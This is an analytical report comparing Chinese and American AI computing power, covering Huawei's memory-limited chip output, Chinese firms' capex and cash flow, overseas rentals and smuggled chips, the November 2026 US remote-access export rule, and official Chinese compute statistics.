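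On these assumptions, Chinese HBM would be enough for just under a million H100e of Huawei chips in 2028. Nvidia would produce close to 100 million H100e, hence the forecast of about 1%.

That forecast leaves out chips that use Chinese memory other than HBM, such as the 950PR, so it understates Huawei's total output without foreign memory. If the 950PR's memory is all Chinese, Chinese memory of both kinds supports about 500,000 H100e in 2026, or 2% of Nvidia's output, compared with 0.5% for Chinese HBM alone. Huawei could keep making chips like the 950PR after 2026, although its roadmap doesn't include any and their slow memory suits them to fewer tasks. Measuring by memory bandwidth raises Huawei's 2028 share from 1% to about 3%.

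Epoch AI separates the gap into the amount of HBM each company can use and the computing power it pairs with each gigabyte.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei, using Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

In 2026, the memory shortage explains most of the gap. By 2028, Huawei's weaker processors matter almost as much. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on a chip. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. SMIC's next process should fit only about 20% more.

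Huawei can make a chip more powerful by putting more silicon into it, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of dies the size of a smartphone processor (137 square millimetres) work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would. At the same defect rate, about 18% of the 910C's dies would work, compared with 35% of the smaller dies in the 950 series. The real rates aren't public, but the example shows how much Huawei could increase chip output by making a less powerful chip.

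### Chinese plans and a more optimistic forecast

Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two chip generations, the Ascend 960 and 970. It also plans to compensate for weak chips by connecting more of them, up to 8,192 in one system in late 2026 and 15,488 a year later. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, will release its Zhenwu V900 in the first quarter of 2027, according to 饶. These plans could help Chinese firms get more from each chip, but they don't increase the supply of memory.

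More memory factories would let Huawei make more AI chips. By some estimates, China will produce 1.4 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's optimistic case assumes 2 million, with 30% going to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei could then make the equivalent of 12–18 million Nvidia H100s in 2030, or 14 to 20 times its 2026 output. Epoch AI stresses that this would still be only 12–18% of what Nvidia makes in 2028.

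Whether chips or money is the tighter limit depends on how chip supply compares with Chinese firms' own budgets, not with Nvidia's output. Those budgets are a fraction of the American ones. An output of 12–18 million H100e would equal half to three-quarters of everything Nvidia is making in 2026. If that many chips were on sale, Chinese firms might well run out of money first.

### What extra money buys

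Tencent is the clearest case of chips limiting capex. Its capex drifted down in 2025 because it had trouble getting chips, according to Rhodium Group. Alibaba could make its own chips and had better access to overseas data centres. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan of free cash flow that year, so a lack of cash doesn't explain the difference. Tencent's capex rebounded in 2026 once supply improved.

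When supply is fixed, a bigger budget mostly raises prices. Huawei's 1.5 million chips would cost $30 billion at the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed for a 950DT, and $56 billion at Huawei's September asking price, for the same computing power. The true totals are probably lower, because half of the chips are 950PRs with cheaper memory, but they are still of the same order as the Chinese platform firms' chip budgets. If the four firms spend about $122 billion this year, with 70–85% going to AI and half of that to accelerators, they have $43–52 billion for chips. State telecoms firms and AI developers also want to buy these chips.

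Alibaba's capex was 60% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, partly because chip components became more expensive and the company bought conventional processors. These processors are useful, but they can't replace accelerators.

Firms can also pay early, as Tencent may be doing with its prepayments for computing power. When the number of chips is fixed, a prepayment may get one firm its chips sooner, but it makes another firm wait longer. Prepayments increase the total supply of chips only if a supplier uses the money to expand, and a chip takes about five months to finish even after a factory has the capacity to start it.

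### Cash is running short too

Rhodium Group argues that money, as well as chip supply, already limits Chinese AI spending. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. The third quarter was much worse, with free cash flow of minus 34.5 billion yuan at Alibaba and minus 69.1 billion at Tencent.

Part of this strain may come from the chip shortage. Without Tencent's 86 billion yuan of prepayments, the two companies' combined deficit in the third quarter would have been 18 billion yuan instead of 104 billion. If Tencent is paying early to secure scarce chips, a larger supply would also ease its cash problem.

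AI revenue doesn't yet cover the investment. In the third quarter, Alibaba earned 17.9 billion yuan from AI-related cloud products, equal to 35% of its capex. Its division for AI models and apps brought in 4.4 billion yuan, or 9% of capex, and lost 10.5 billion. The older businesses that fund the investment are growing slowly. Alibaba's revenue from merchants' advertising and fees in China fell 5%, its second quarterly decline in a row, although it rose 1% after adjusting for a new subsidy scheme. Rhodium Group sees weak household spending as a risk for all three companies because it could hurt the older businesses that fund their AI investment.

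American companies' cash flow has fallen similarly. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle generated $191 billion in cash flow in 2025 and only $14 billion in the first half of 2026. But they could borrow on a scale that Chinese firms haven't attempted. In those six months they borrowed a net $163 billion, mostly through long-term bonds. That is more than Rhodium Group expects all the Chinese firms it covers to spend on AI in all of 2026.

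Chinese firms rely on bank loans and share sales. Alibaba sold HK$80 billion ($10 billion) of new shares in August to pay for AI. Rhodium Group concludes that further expansion probably depends on the stock market, because Chinese AI firms still have far less revenue and profit than American ones. Their limited use of bonds could also mean that the largest companies can still borrow more. In September, 丁's article on ByteDance described banks as scrambling to lend.

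### Which limit binds in 2027 and 2028

Chip supply appears to be the tighter limit now. Huawei has raised its prices and Nvidia is rationing a workstation card, whereas if money were the tighter limit, suppliers would have unsold chips and would be cutting prices. The H200s in Hong Kong are unsold or undelivered because Beijing won't let them in, not because buyers lack money.

At the server prices ChinaTalk reported, 600,000 H200s would cost $24–38 billion. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spend about $21 billion a quarter on capex, and their cash flow is already negative. If the chips were released, the firms would have to borrow or sell shares to buy a large part of them. The financial limit therefore isn't far above the chip limit.

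Chips will probably still be the tighter limit in 2027. If CXMT's production grows evenly through each year and a chip takes five months to finish, nearly four times as much Chinese HBM will go into chips completed in 2027 as in 2026. Huawei could use it to make chips that provide roughly 450,000 H100e. But Huawei's chips with HBM, whether Chinese or foreign, provide about 500,000 H100e this year, so the new Chinese memory would do little more than replace the foreign stockpile. Much of the 39% capex growth that Rhodium Group forecasts for 2027 will go toward higher prices unless Huawei makes many more chips with ordinary memory or Nvidia's cards arrive in large numbers.

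Alibaba's forecast also suggests that chip supply is the tighter limit. Its chief executive, Wu Yongming, expects cloud revenue to grow 30–45% next year, compared with 53% growth in AI cloud and computing services in the third quarter. Wu blamed the slower growth on new export rules on computing power and uncertainty about supplies, not a lack of funds.

Money could replace chips as the tighter limit in 2028. CXMT should be making far more HBM by then, and Wu expects T-Head's chip supply to keep growing through 2027 and 2028. But Wu doesn't expect Alibaba's cash flow to turn positive until the second half of 2028, after its heaviest spending, so the company would need the most outside money just as chips became easier to buy. Wu expects investments in AI computing to pay for themselves within three years, which would make that money easier to raise. A fall in the stock market before 2028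 would make money the tighter limit even while chips were still scarce.

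## How much computing power do the capital-spending figures miss?

Chinese firms use far more computing power than they own. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that they rent about 1.03 million H100 equivalents (H100e) outside China, equal to more than half of all the AI computing power inside the country. The American hyperscalers' capital-spending figures miss more in absolute terms, perhaps as much as 3.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, but that would add only about a quarter to what those companies own. Counting the missing capacity therefore narrows the gap proportionally. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 could cut off much of the capacity Chinese firms rent.

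### Accelerators rented abroad

Until that rule, US export controls restricted where chips could be shipped but not who could use them remotely. The US export-control agency, BIS, advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power remotely fell outside its rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't import an Nvidia B200 could therefore lawfully rent one in Malaysia.

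Nobody has counted these rentals directly. ChinaTalk assigned a range of possible sizes to each known overseas cluster and to data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, then added a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. A simulation that drew random values from these ranges gave a median of 1.026 million H100e and a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The biggest source of uncertainty is the cluster that ByteDance rents from Oracle in Johor, Malaysia.

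The cloud companies could answer this question, but they don't publish the share of their computing power that serves Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked all four major American providers, and none gave a figure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* suggests the providers don't tell the US government either.

A rough check against data-centre leases suggests that ChinaTalk's median is plausible. Everlyn and colleagues expect Chinese hyperscalers' overseas leasing to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts, which implies about 2 gigawatts now. At 640 H100e per megawatt, the density of Amazon's New Carlisle site, 2 gigawatts could hold 1.3 million H100e. Some of the space is probably still empty or used for ordinary cloud servers, which would make the real number lower. But the leasing figure excludes hundreds of thousands of GPUs that Chinese firms rent from Western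 clouds.

Individual deals are easy to miss. ByteDance uses more than 2,000 B200s in Norway owned by Nscale, a British cloud company, as Morales reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (2026). Nscale's filing for a US stock listing didn't mention ByteDance directly, but a supporting document listed a Singapore company called Spring as a significant customer. Spring is a ByteDance subsidiary and provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. The B200s amount to about 5,000 H100e, so reaching ChinaTalk's median would take about 200 deals of that size.

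Most of the capacity is in Southeast Asia. DayOne, a Singapore data-centre company, earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, which Reuters presumes is ByteDance, according to 황 (2026), in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*. In October, DayOne secured about $3.67 billion more in financing to expand in Johor.

Building 1.03 million H100e would cost $26 billion at Carpinelli and colleagues' $4.5 million per GB200 rack, or $51 billion at New Carlisle's costs. Rhodium Group's broad group of Chinese firms spent about $64 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Most of the $26–51 billion is probably not in Chinese capex, though some may be, because ChinaTalk's estimate includes clusters that Chinese companies built abroad themselves.

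The delay in sending data between countries is unlikely to stop Chinese firms from using this capacity for large training runs, though ChinaTalk thinks it might. Training depends on fast links between the chips in a cluster, and those links are just as fast if the engineers are in another country. According to 황, the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were already training models in Southeast Asia. Chinese law on sending user data abroad is a more likely obstacle, as a reader pointed out in reply to ChinaTalk.

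### Smuggled chips

Estimates of how many restricted chips have entered China illegally differ widely. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) covered only 2024, while ChinaTalk and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) give totals up to the end of 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 193,500–1,345,000 |
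| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million |

The first two estimates aren't independent. ChinaTalk took CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, counted each as one H100e, and added 312,000 for 2025 from a similar simulation. The 2025 figure rose 30%, from 240,000, after US prosecutors' allegations in a single case involving $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips became public, and it could easily change again.

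Epoch AI started from indictments and investigative reporting, which document nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips, and then allowed for undetected smuggling. The bottom of its range is therefore close to the documented amount, and its median estimate is a little over twice that amount.

Customs records also suggest smuggling, but they cover less of it. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 57,000 H100e of H200 servers at $450,000 each, or 107,000 H100e of B300 servers at $600,000 each. Even the higher figure is a sixth of Epoch AI's median estimate. Smuggled chips also come through other countries, and the two countries' records can differ for reasons other than smuggling.

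Adding all of these chips to what Chinese capex buys would be wrong, because if a platform firm bought some of them, the money is already in its accounts. Chips that a small cloud company bought and rents out are missing from the platform firms' capex. No published estimate divides the total between these cases. Smuggled chips may also deliver less than their rated speed in a large cluster because Nvidia won't service them, although ChinaTalk notes that other engineers might be able to.

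### Leased buildings and state-funded capacity in China

When companies lease data centres inside China, their capital-spending figures leave out the cost of the buildings, not the chips. By Everlyn and colleagues' figures, ByteDance occupies nearly 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, almost all of it rented. At $6–7.1 million per megawatt, building that much would cost landlords $29–34 billion.

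A company that leases its data centers can buy more hardware with each dollar of capex than one that builds them. In ChinaTalk's 400-megawatt example, a site filled with Huawei's CloudMatrix systems costs $6.6 billion to build and equip, of which $4.2 billion is for AI hardware. A tenant would spend only the $4.2 billion, so each dollar of its capex would buy 57% more hardware. At Huawei's September price for the 950DT, the advantage shrinks to about 10% because hardware makes up a larger share of the total cost. American hyperscalers lease too, so only the difference between the two countries' leasing affects the comparison, and there are no good figures for that difference.

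Much of the landlords' spending is also hard to trace. GDS and VNET, the only two Chinese data-centre landlords listed in the US, signed 1.3 gigawatts of large orders in the first half of 2026. But Everlyn and colleagues find that the two have won barely a third of ByteDance's and Alibaba's orders since 2024. Several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares.

A total for the four platform firms also leaves out the state telecoms firms, which have a third of national capacity, or about 8 gigawatts. Rhodium Group's broader figure of $139 billion for 2026 includes the telecoms firms' spending.

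A shortage of chips limits how much AI computing power the government's plan for computing networks can add, although at about $60 billion a year the plan looks like a much larger omission. At early-2026 prices, $60 billion would build and equip CloudMatrix sites with 1.4 million H100e, while Huawei's total output for 2026 is about 880,000 H100e. With supply this tight, state money mainly affects which Chinese organisation gets the chips. Counts based on chip production, such as ChinaTalk's, already include those chips, whoever buys them.

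China's grid companies plan to spend even more, over 5 trillion yuan ($746 billion) between 2026 and 2030, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Data centres benefit, but so does every other electricity user. Utilities pay for most of the American grid too, so neither country's hyperscaler capex includes grid spending.

### American computing power outside the hyperscalers

The five American hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, leaving 29% for everyone else. About 10% of the world's total since 2022 has ended up in China. The remaining 19% or so would be 3.8 million H100 equivalents if the world total was 20 million.

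This 19% is an upper limit on what the American total misses. It includes specialist cloud firms, which mainly rent out accelerators, as well as SpaceX and AI developers that own their chips. But it also includes governments and companies in other countries, some of which rent their chips to Chinese firms.

According to Epoch AI, SpaceX's Colossus 2 site in Tennessee is the world's biggest AI data centre, and Huawei's site in Horinger has only 7% as much computing power. Horinger has about 81,000 H100e, so Colossus 2 must have around 1.2 million. No hyperscaler owns Colossus 2, yet it has more computing power than ChinaTalk's median estimate for everything Chinese firms rent abroad. The Colossus figure is from November 2026 and ChinaTalk's is from earlier in the year, so Chinese rentals may have grown since.

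AI developers also raise far more money in the United States, where private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China, according to Stan's *China's AI financing gap* (2026). Adding that money to the hyperscalers' capex would count many data centres twice, because developers spend much of it on renting from hyperscalers. For example, Anthropic uses the New Carlisle data centre, but Amazon paid for it.

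The hyperscaler total also misses part of OpenAI's Stargate project. At New Carlisle's cost of $32 million per megawatt, the 10 gigawatts in the original plan would cost about $320 billion. Oracle is supplying some of that capacity and its share is already in the total, so only the data centres and chips that OpenAI's other partners pay for are missing.

Long-term commitments look even larger. By the end of October, five American companies had committed more than $3 trillion to leases, construction, energy and equipment, according to JRJ's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026). Alphabet accounted for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier, and Meta for over $800 billion. The article is an AI-generated brief, but its Alphabet figure is consistent with the company's $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, which excludes leases.

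These promises equal about four years of spending at the 2026 rate, but they provide little computing power today. Many are orders that will count as capital spending later, but ordinary leases, such as those for a specialist cloud firm's chips, may never count.

### Ownership, location and use

When ByteDance rents chips in Malaysia from Oracle, Oracle's purchase of the chips counts as American capital spending, but a Chinese company uses the computing power. Analysts can count those chips by owner (Oracle), location (Malaysia) or user (ByteDance).

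Suppose American firms own 1,000,000 H100e, with 900,000 in the US and 100,000 in Malaysia. Chinese firms own 100,000, all in China, and ByteDance rents 60,000 of Oracle's H100e in Malaysia. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation works with real ones.

| Basis | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10% |
| Location | 100,000 | 900,000 | 11% |
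| Use | 160,000 | 940,000 | 17% |

When computing power is counted by who uses it, adding the rented 60,000 to the Chinese total changes the ratio much more than subtracting it from the American total. Even if the five hyperscalers owned every chip in ChinaTalk's estimate of overseas rentals, subtracting those chips would reduce the hyperscalers' 14 million H100e by only 7%.

Capital spending reflects who owns the chips, because it records who bought them. The ratio based on use is the best guide to how much AI each side can train and serve. Location affects how secure that computing power is, because the US government can restrict Chinese companies' rental of chips in Malaysia much more easily than it can disable a chip in Inner Mongolia.

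According to Epoch AI's import data, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so China has received about 14% as much as the United States. The ratio must be higher when measured by who uses the computing power rather than where it is located, because Chinese firms also rent computing power, most of it in third countries.

The choice also affects how dependent China seems on American chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China. But ChinaTalk counts only about 700,000 H100e of Huawei chips, fewer than its median estimate for overseas rentals, which are probably almost all Nvidia chips. Chinese firms therefore still rely more on Nvidia than on Huawei for the computing power they use.

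### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The US government has now restricted these rentals. BIS issued the new rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, and it took effect on 19 November 2026. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster describes the rule's two main parts.

The first part applies worldwide. A company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Overseas subsidiaries count too, so ByteDance can't avoid the rule by renting through a Singapore subsidiary.

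The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s. Nscale's B200s in Norway total more than six times the limit. The rule combines data centres that work as a single system, so operators can't avoid it by dividing chips among them. To rent ChinaTalk's 1.03 million H100e without a licence, Chinese firms would need about 1,350 separate data centres, each just under the limit.

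The second part requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) says these reports are monthly. The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so Oracle could send chips to Johor for American customers without a licence but would still need one to send a large number for ByteDance. An earlier draft also named Norway and South Africa, according to 황.

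Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that keep serving them without one could "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to an operator that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, but a weaker one to an operator that has finished buying.

The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, which could let ByteDance keep many of the chips that choose videos for TikTok. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a chip is running a recommendation system or training a language model. Because the rule controls exports, it also may not cover chips that Chinese firms rent inside the United States. Stan describes it as covering data centres anywhere, while Wiley describes it as covering certain foreign data-centre activities.

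Chinese cloud companies and AI developers tried to secure more Nvidia capacity abroad before the rule arrived, according to a Reuters report cited by 황. Lenders have since become more cautious. By 25 November, four loans worth $7.8 billion to Asian data-centre operators with Chinese customers had faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, according to a Bloomberg report that Faisal summarises in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (2026). Bloomberg didn't report any cancellations.

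Tencent expects the rule to hurt training more than inference. Its president, Martin Lau, said the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer to train and the rule "sets everyone back in China", as Ganglani reports in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (2026). But Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, expected no effect on the cloud business, which mainly runs finished models and can do so on a small number of Chinese chips.

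Alibaba warned in November that it might lower its long-term target of building more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. That target is more than 80% of China's data-centre capacity today. The company called its assessment preliminary.

Alibaba also plans to invest more in Chinese chips and their supply chain. It expects most of the AI computing power it adds after 2027 to come from its own chip unit, T-Head, according to Caixin. That would make capex a better guide to Alibaba's computing power, because the company would be buying chips it now rents.

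Chinese firms would lose more than a third of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates they can use if every overseas rental ended. They will probably keep some of the rented capacity through licences, exemptions and small contracts. Replacing all of that capacity with Chinese chips would take about 14 months of Huawei's production at the 2026 rate.

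## How large is the gap in delivered computing power?

In 2026, Chinese firms are spending 15–19% as much on AI as American firms but adding only roughly 5–10% as much AI computing power. The gap in total computing power is smaller. At the end of 2025, China had about 13% as much AI computing power as the United States, or 20% including the capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Both percentages are probably falling.

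These figures come from two separate calculations. One converts capital spending into compute, and the other counts chips.

### Converting 2026 spending into compute

The simplest way to estimate the gap is to multiply the spending ratio by the ratio of compute per dollar. At early-2026 prices, a Chinese data centre delivered 77% as much output per dollar as an American one if it used Huawei's CloudMatrix, and 57% if it used Nvidia's H200. Chinese hyperscalers spend 13–20% as much as US ones, so by this estimate they get 7–15% as much computing power.

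That range needs updating because few H200s reached mainland China in 2026, so the 57% hardly applies, and because Huawei has raised its prices. Both percentages also assume that memory bandwidth limits the work. In H100e, the unit used for the chip counts, the CloudMatrix site delivered 59% as much per dollar as the American site. A site with Huawei's newer 950DT delivers between 30% and 62% as much, depending on the chip's price. About half the American figure is a reasonable average for the year.

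| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending ratio | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Ratio of AI shares | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Ratio of compute per dollar (H100e) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| **Compute ratio (H100e)** | **3%** | **8.5%** | **15%** |
| Ratio of inference per dollar | 0.48 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| **Compute ratio (inference)** | **5%** | **13%** | **24%** |

The low and high cases are unlikely because all three inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction. Changing one input at a time gives a more realistic range of 5–10%.

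| Input changed | Range of the input | Compute ratio (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 0.30–0.62 | 5.1–10.5% |
| Spending ratio | 0.13–0.20 | 6.5–10% |
| AI shares | 0.8–1.2 | 6.8–10.2% |

The result is most sensitive to compute per dollar, and most of the uncertainty in that figure comes from the price of a single Huawei chip. ByteDance's budget accounts for most of the uncertainty in the spending ratio but has less effect on the result. Measuring inference instead of peak arithmetic raises the central result from 8.5% to 13%, as large a change as any input could cause.

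The central case compares Huawei's chips with Nvidia's and leaves out the cheaper chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. If those chips give American companies 25% more compute per dollar, the ratio falls to about 7%.

The result also has to fit the chip supply. If the four Chinese platform firms spend $122 billion in 2026 and just over three-quarters goes to AI, their AI spending will be about $95 billion. At 10,000 H100e per billion dollars, half the rate of Amazon's New Carlisle site, that would buy 950,000 H100e, or 86% of the 1.1 million that all Chinese chip designers are expected to make this year. Other Chinese buyers need some of those chips, so the platform firms probably can't get that many. They may be making up some of the difference with Nvidia chips, but some of the money is probably going to higher prices, conventional processors, and buildings that don't have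 their chips yet. The true ratio is therefore more likely to be below 8.5% than above it.

### Counting the chips

Chip counts avoid the problem of prices, but they differ in which chips they include. The ratios below use a world stock of 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025. The five US hyperscalers owned 71% of that stock, and about 72% of it was located in the United States, so the American total is a little over 14 million H100e by either measure.

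| Estimate | Published | Chinese side | Ratio to US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners | April 2026 | just over 5% of the world total | 7% |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | October 2026 | about 10% of the world total | 14% |
| ChinaTalk, supply | spring 2026 | 2.8 million H100e (1.8–4.8 million) | 20% (13–33%) |
| ChinaTalk, demand | spring 2026 | 2.8 million H100e (1.9–5.6 million) | 19% (13–39%) |

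The lowest ratio covers only chips that Chinese companies bought legally from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together own less computing power than any one of the top US hyperscalers, and that their share has fallen over time. Google has about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), nearly five times the Chinese total. Its own TPUs provide almost 4 million of that (range 3.1 to 4.5 million).

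To get these figures, Epoch AI starts from chipmakers' reported revenue, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, capital spending and analysts' estimates. A simulation turns the uncertainty in each step into a range. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Weeks or months can then pass before the chips are running, so a count of chips in working data centres would be lower than a count of chips sold, in both countries. This delay matters because the stock is growing so fast. In early January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of just over 15 million H100 equivalents, about a quarter below the later estimate for the end of 2025.

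Epoch AI's import data puts China's share at about 10%, twice the share in the ownership data. Chips missing from the ownership data could explain the whole difference. Chinese companies' recorded purchases come to about 1.05 million H100e. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e and about 200,000 from smaller Chinese chip designers gives 1.9 million, or just under 10% of the world total. Epoch AI's range for smuggling would put China's share anywhere from about 8% to 14%.

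ChinaTalk's count is higher again because it adds chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

| Source of compute | Median (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

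Alibaba's T-Head, the largest Chinese designer after Huawei, had sold about 470,000 chips. ChinaTalk counts each as only 0.15 H100e, for a total of 70,500 H100e. Cambricon sold 170,000 chips, equal to 44,000 H100e, and Baidu's Kunlunxin sold 200,000, equal to 26,000 H100e.

ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8–4.8 million for its total, but the ends of that range are almost exactly the sums of the lowest and highest figures for the four sources. All four estimates are unlikely to be far too low, or far too high, at once, so the true 90% range is narrower if their errors are independent. However, the count doesn't subtract chips that have worn out, and several of the figures for smaller designers stop in mid-2025.

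The two organisations' counts aren't independent either, because ChinaTalk takes its figures for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei from Epoch AI. Their agreement on those chips is therefore little evidence that the figures are accurate.

### Estimating compute from demand

A second ChinaTalk estimate, by Nick Corvino, starts from how much computing power Chinese AI services need. Corvino added up the needs of chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generation, surveillance and other uses, and estimated the total at 237,000 H100e working around the clock. Business customers account for the largest share, about 50,000 H100e. Some 300 million casual chatbot users need only about 1,000.

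Chips serving users aren't busy all the time, so Corvino divided the 237,000 by an assumed 55% utilisation to get 431,000 H100e. Training adds 128,000, based on 298 million chip-hours a year on clusters that run for about four months a year. The total is 558,000 H100e after rounding. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of all the AI chips China has acquired are in use at a given moment, with the rest in transit, newly installed or held in reserve. Dividing by 20% gives 2.8 million H100e.

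Corvino hadn't seen the other ChinaTalk estimate before reaching this number, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because the 20% is a judgement based on conversations and on ranges that others have proposed. The result would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

The final step also appears to count idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all chips in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes idle inference chips and training clusters that are unused for most of the year. On average, about 271,000 H100e are in use, with 237,000 for inference and 34,000 for training if the training chip-hours are spread over the whole year. Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives a stock of 1.4 million H100e, with a range of 0.9 to 2.7 million. The demand estimate is then half the supply estimate, though their ranges still overlap.

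Corvino's projections also show why demand is a poor guide to the stock of chips. If inference demand grew fivefold during 2026 and utilisation stayed the same, China would need 11 million H100e by the end of the year. Chinese firms have no way to get that many, so they would have to meet the demand by using their existing chips much harder or running more efficient models.

### Why official Chinese figures look larger

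The Chinese government publishes a national total for what it calls intelligent computing power, measured in exaFLOPS (EFLOPS). One exaFLOPS is a million trillion operations per second. The total was 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to the National Data Administration report covered in *报告指出：我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026).

That figure is reasonable once converted to the right unit. The National Data Administration measures computing power in 16-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second, half its 8-bit speed. The total therefore equals about 1.6 million H100s. Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's figures imply 1.8 to 1.9 million H100 equivalents inside China at about the same date. Dividing by the 8-bit speed instead would wrongly give 0.8 million.

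The other official totals come from China's industry ministry. The first is reported by Gu (2025) in *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*, the March 2026 total is in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), and the latest is reported by 周 and 赵 (2026) in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*. The September 2025 figure is calculated from the 146% annual growth given in the latest announcement. The H100 column assumes that the ministry also uses 16-bit arithmetic.

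| End of | Official total | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 EFLOPS | 0.8 million |
| September 2025 | about 1,050 EFLOPS | 1.1 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 EFLOPS | 1.9 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 EFLOPS | 2.6 million |

The increase in the last quarter of 2025 is suspiciously large. It equals about 540,000 H100s, more than 60% of what Huawei is expected to make in 2026. The National Data Administration and the ministry may count different facilities, which would explain part of the jump. According to 赵 (2026), in *《2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告》发布*, the research firm IDC expects 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, up 87.9% from 2025. That implies about 1,370 EFLOPS for 2025, 14% below the official figure.

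Some comparisons make the official numbers look far more impressive than they are. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares the March figure with China's entries in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. But the Top500 tests machines with more demanding, higher-precision arithmetic, and China has stopped submitting its most advanced systems. By the Top500's measure, 1,882 EFLOPS would be only 120 to 230 EFLOPS. The ranking also lists individual machines, while the ministry adds up a whole country's AI chips. The United States publishes no such national total, because private companies own most of its AI hardware and measure it in different ways.

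Other comparisons mix AI with ordinary computing. In September 2026, Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering said that China had 21% of global computing capacity and the US 46% (Li, 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). That makes China's capacity 46% of America's, close to the ratio for data-centre capacity of all kinds. Wu's figures probably include conventional servers, as did an earlier national total of 135 EFLOPS in the *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* from CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry.

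The Chinese government's own total of 1,590 EFLOPS contradicts a more extreme claim, that China has 39% of the world's AI computing power and the US 31%. If that total were 39%, the world would have only about 4.1 million H100 equivalents, fewer than Google owns.

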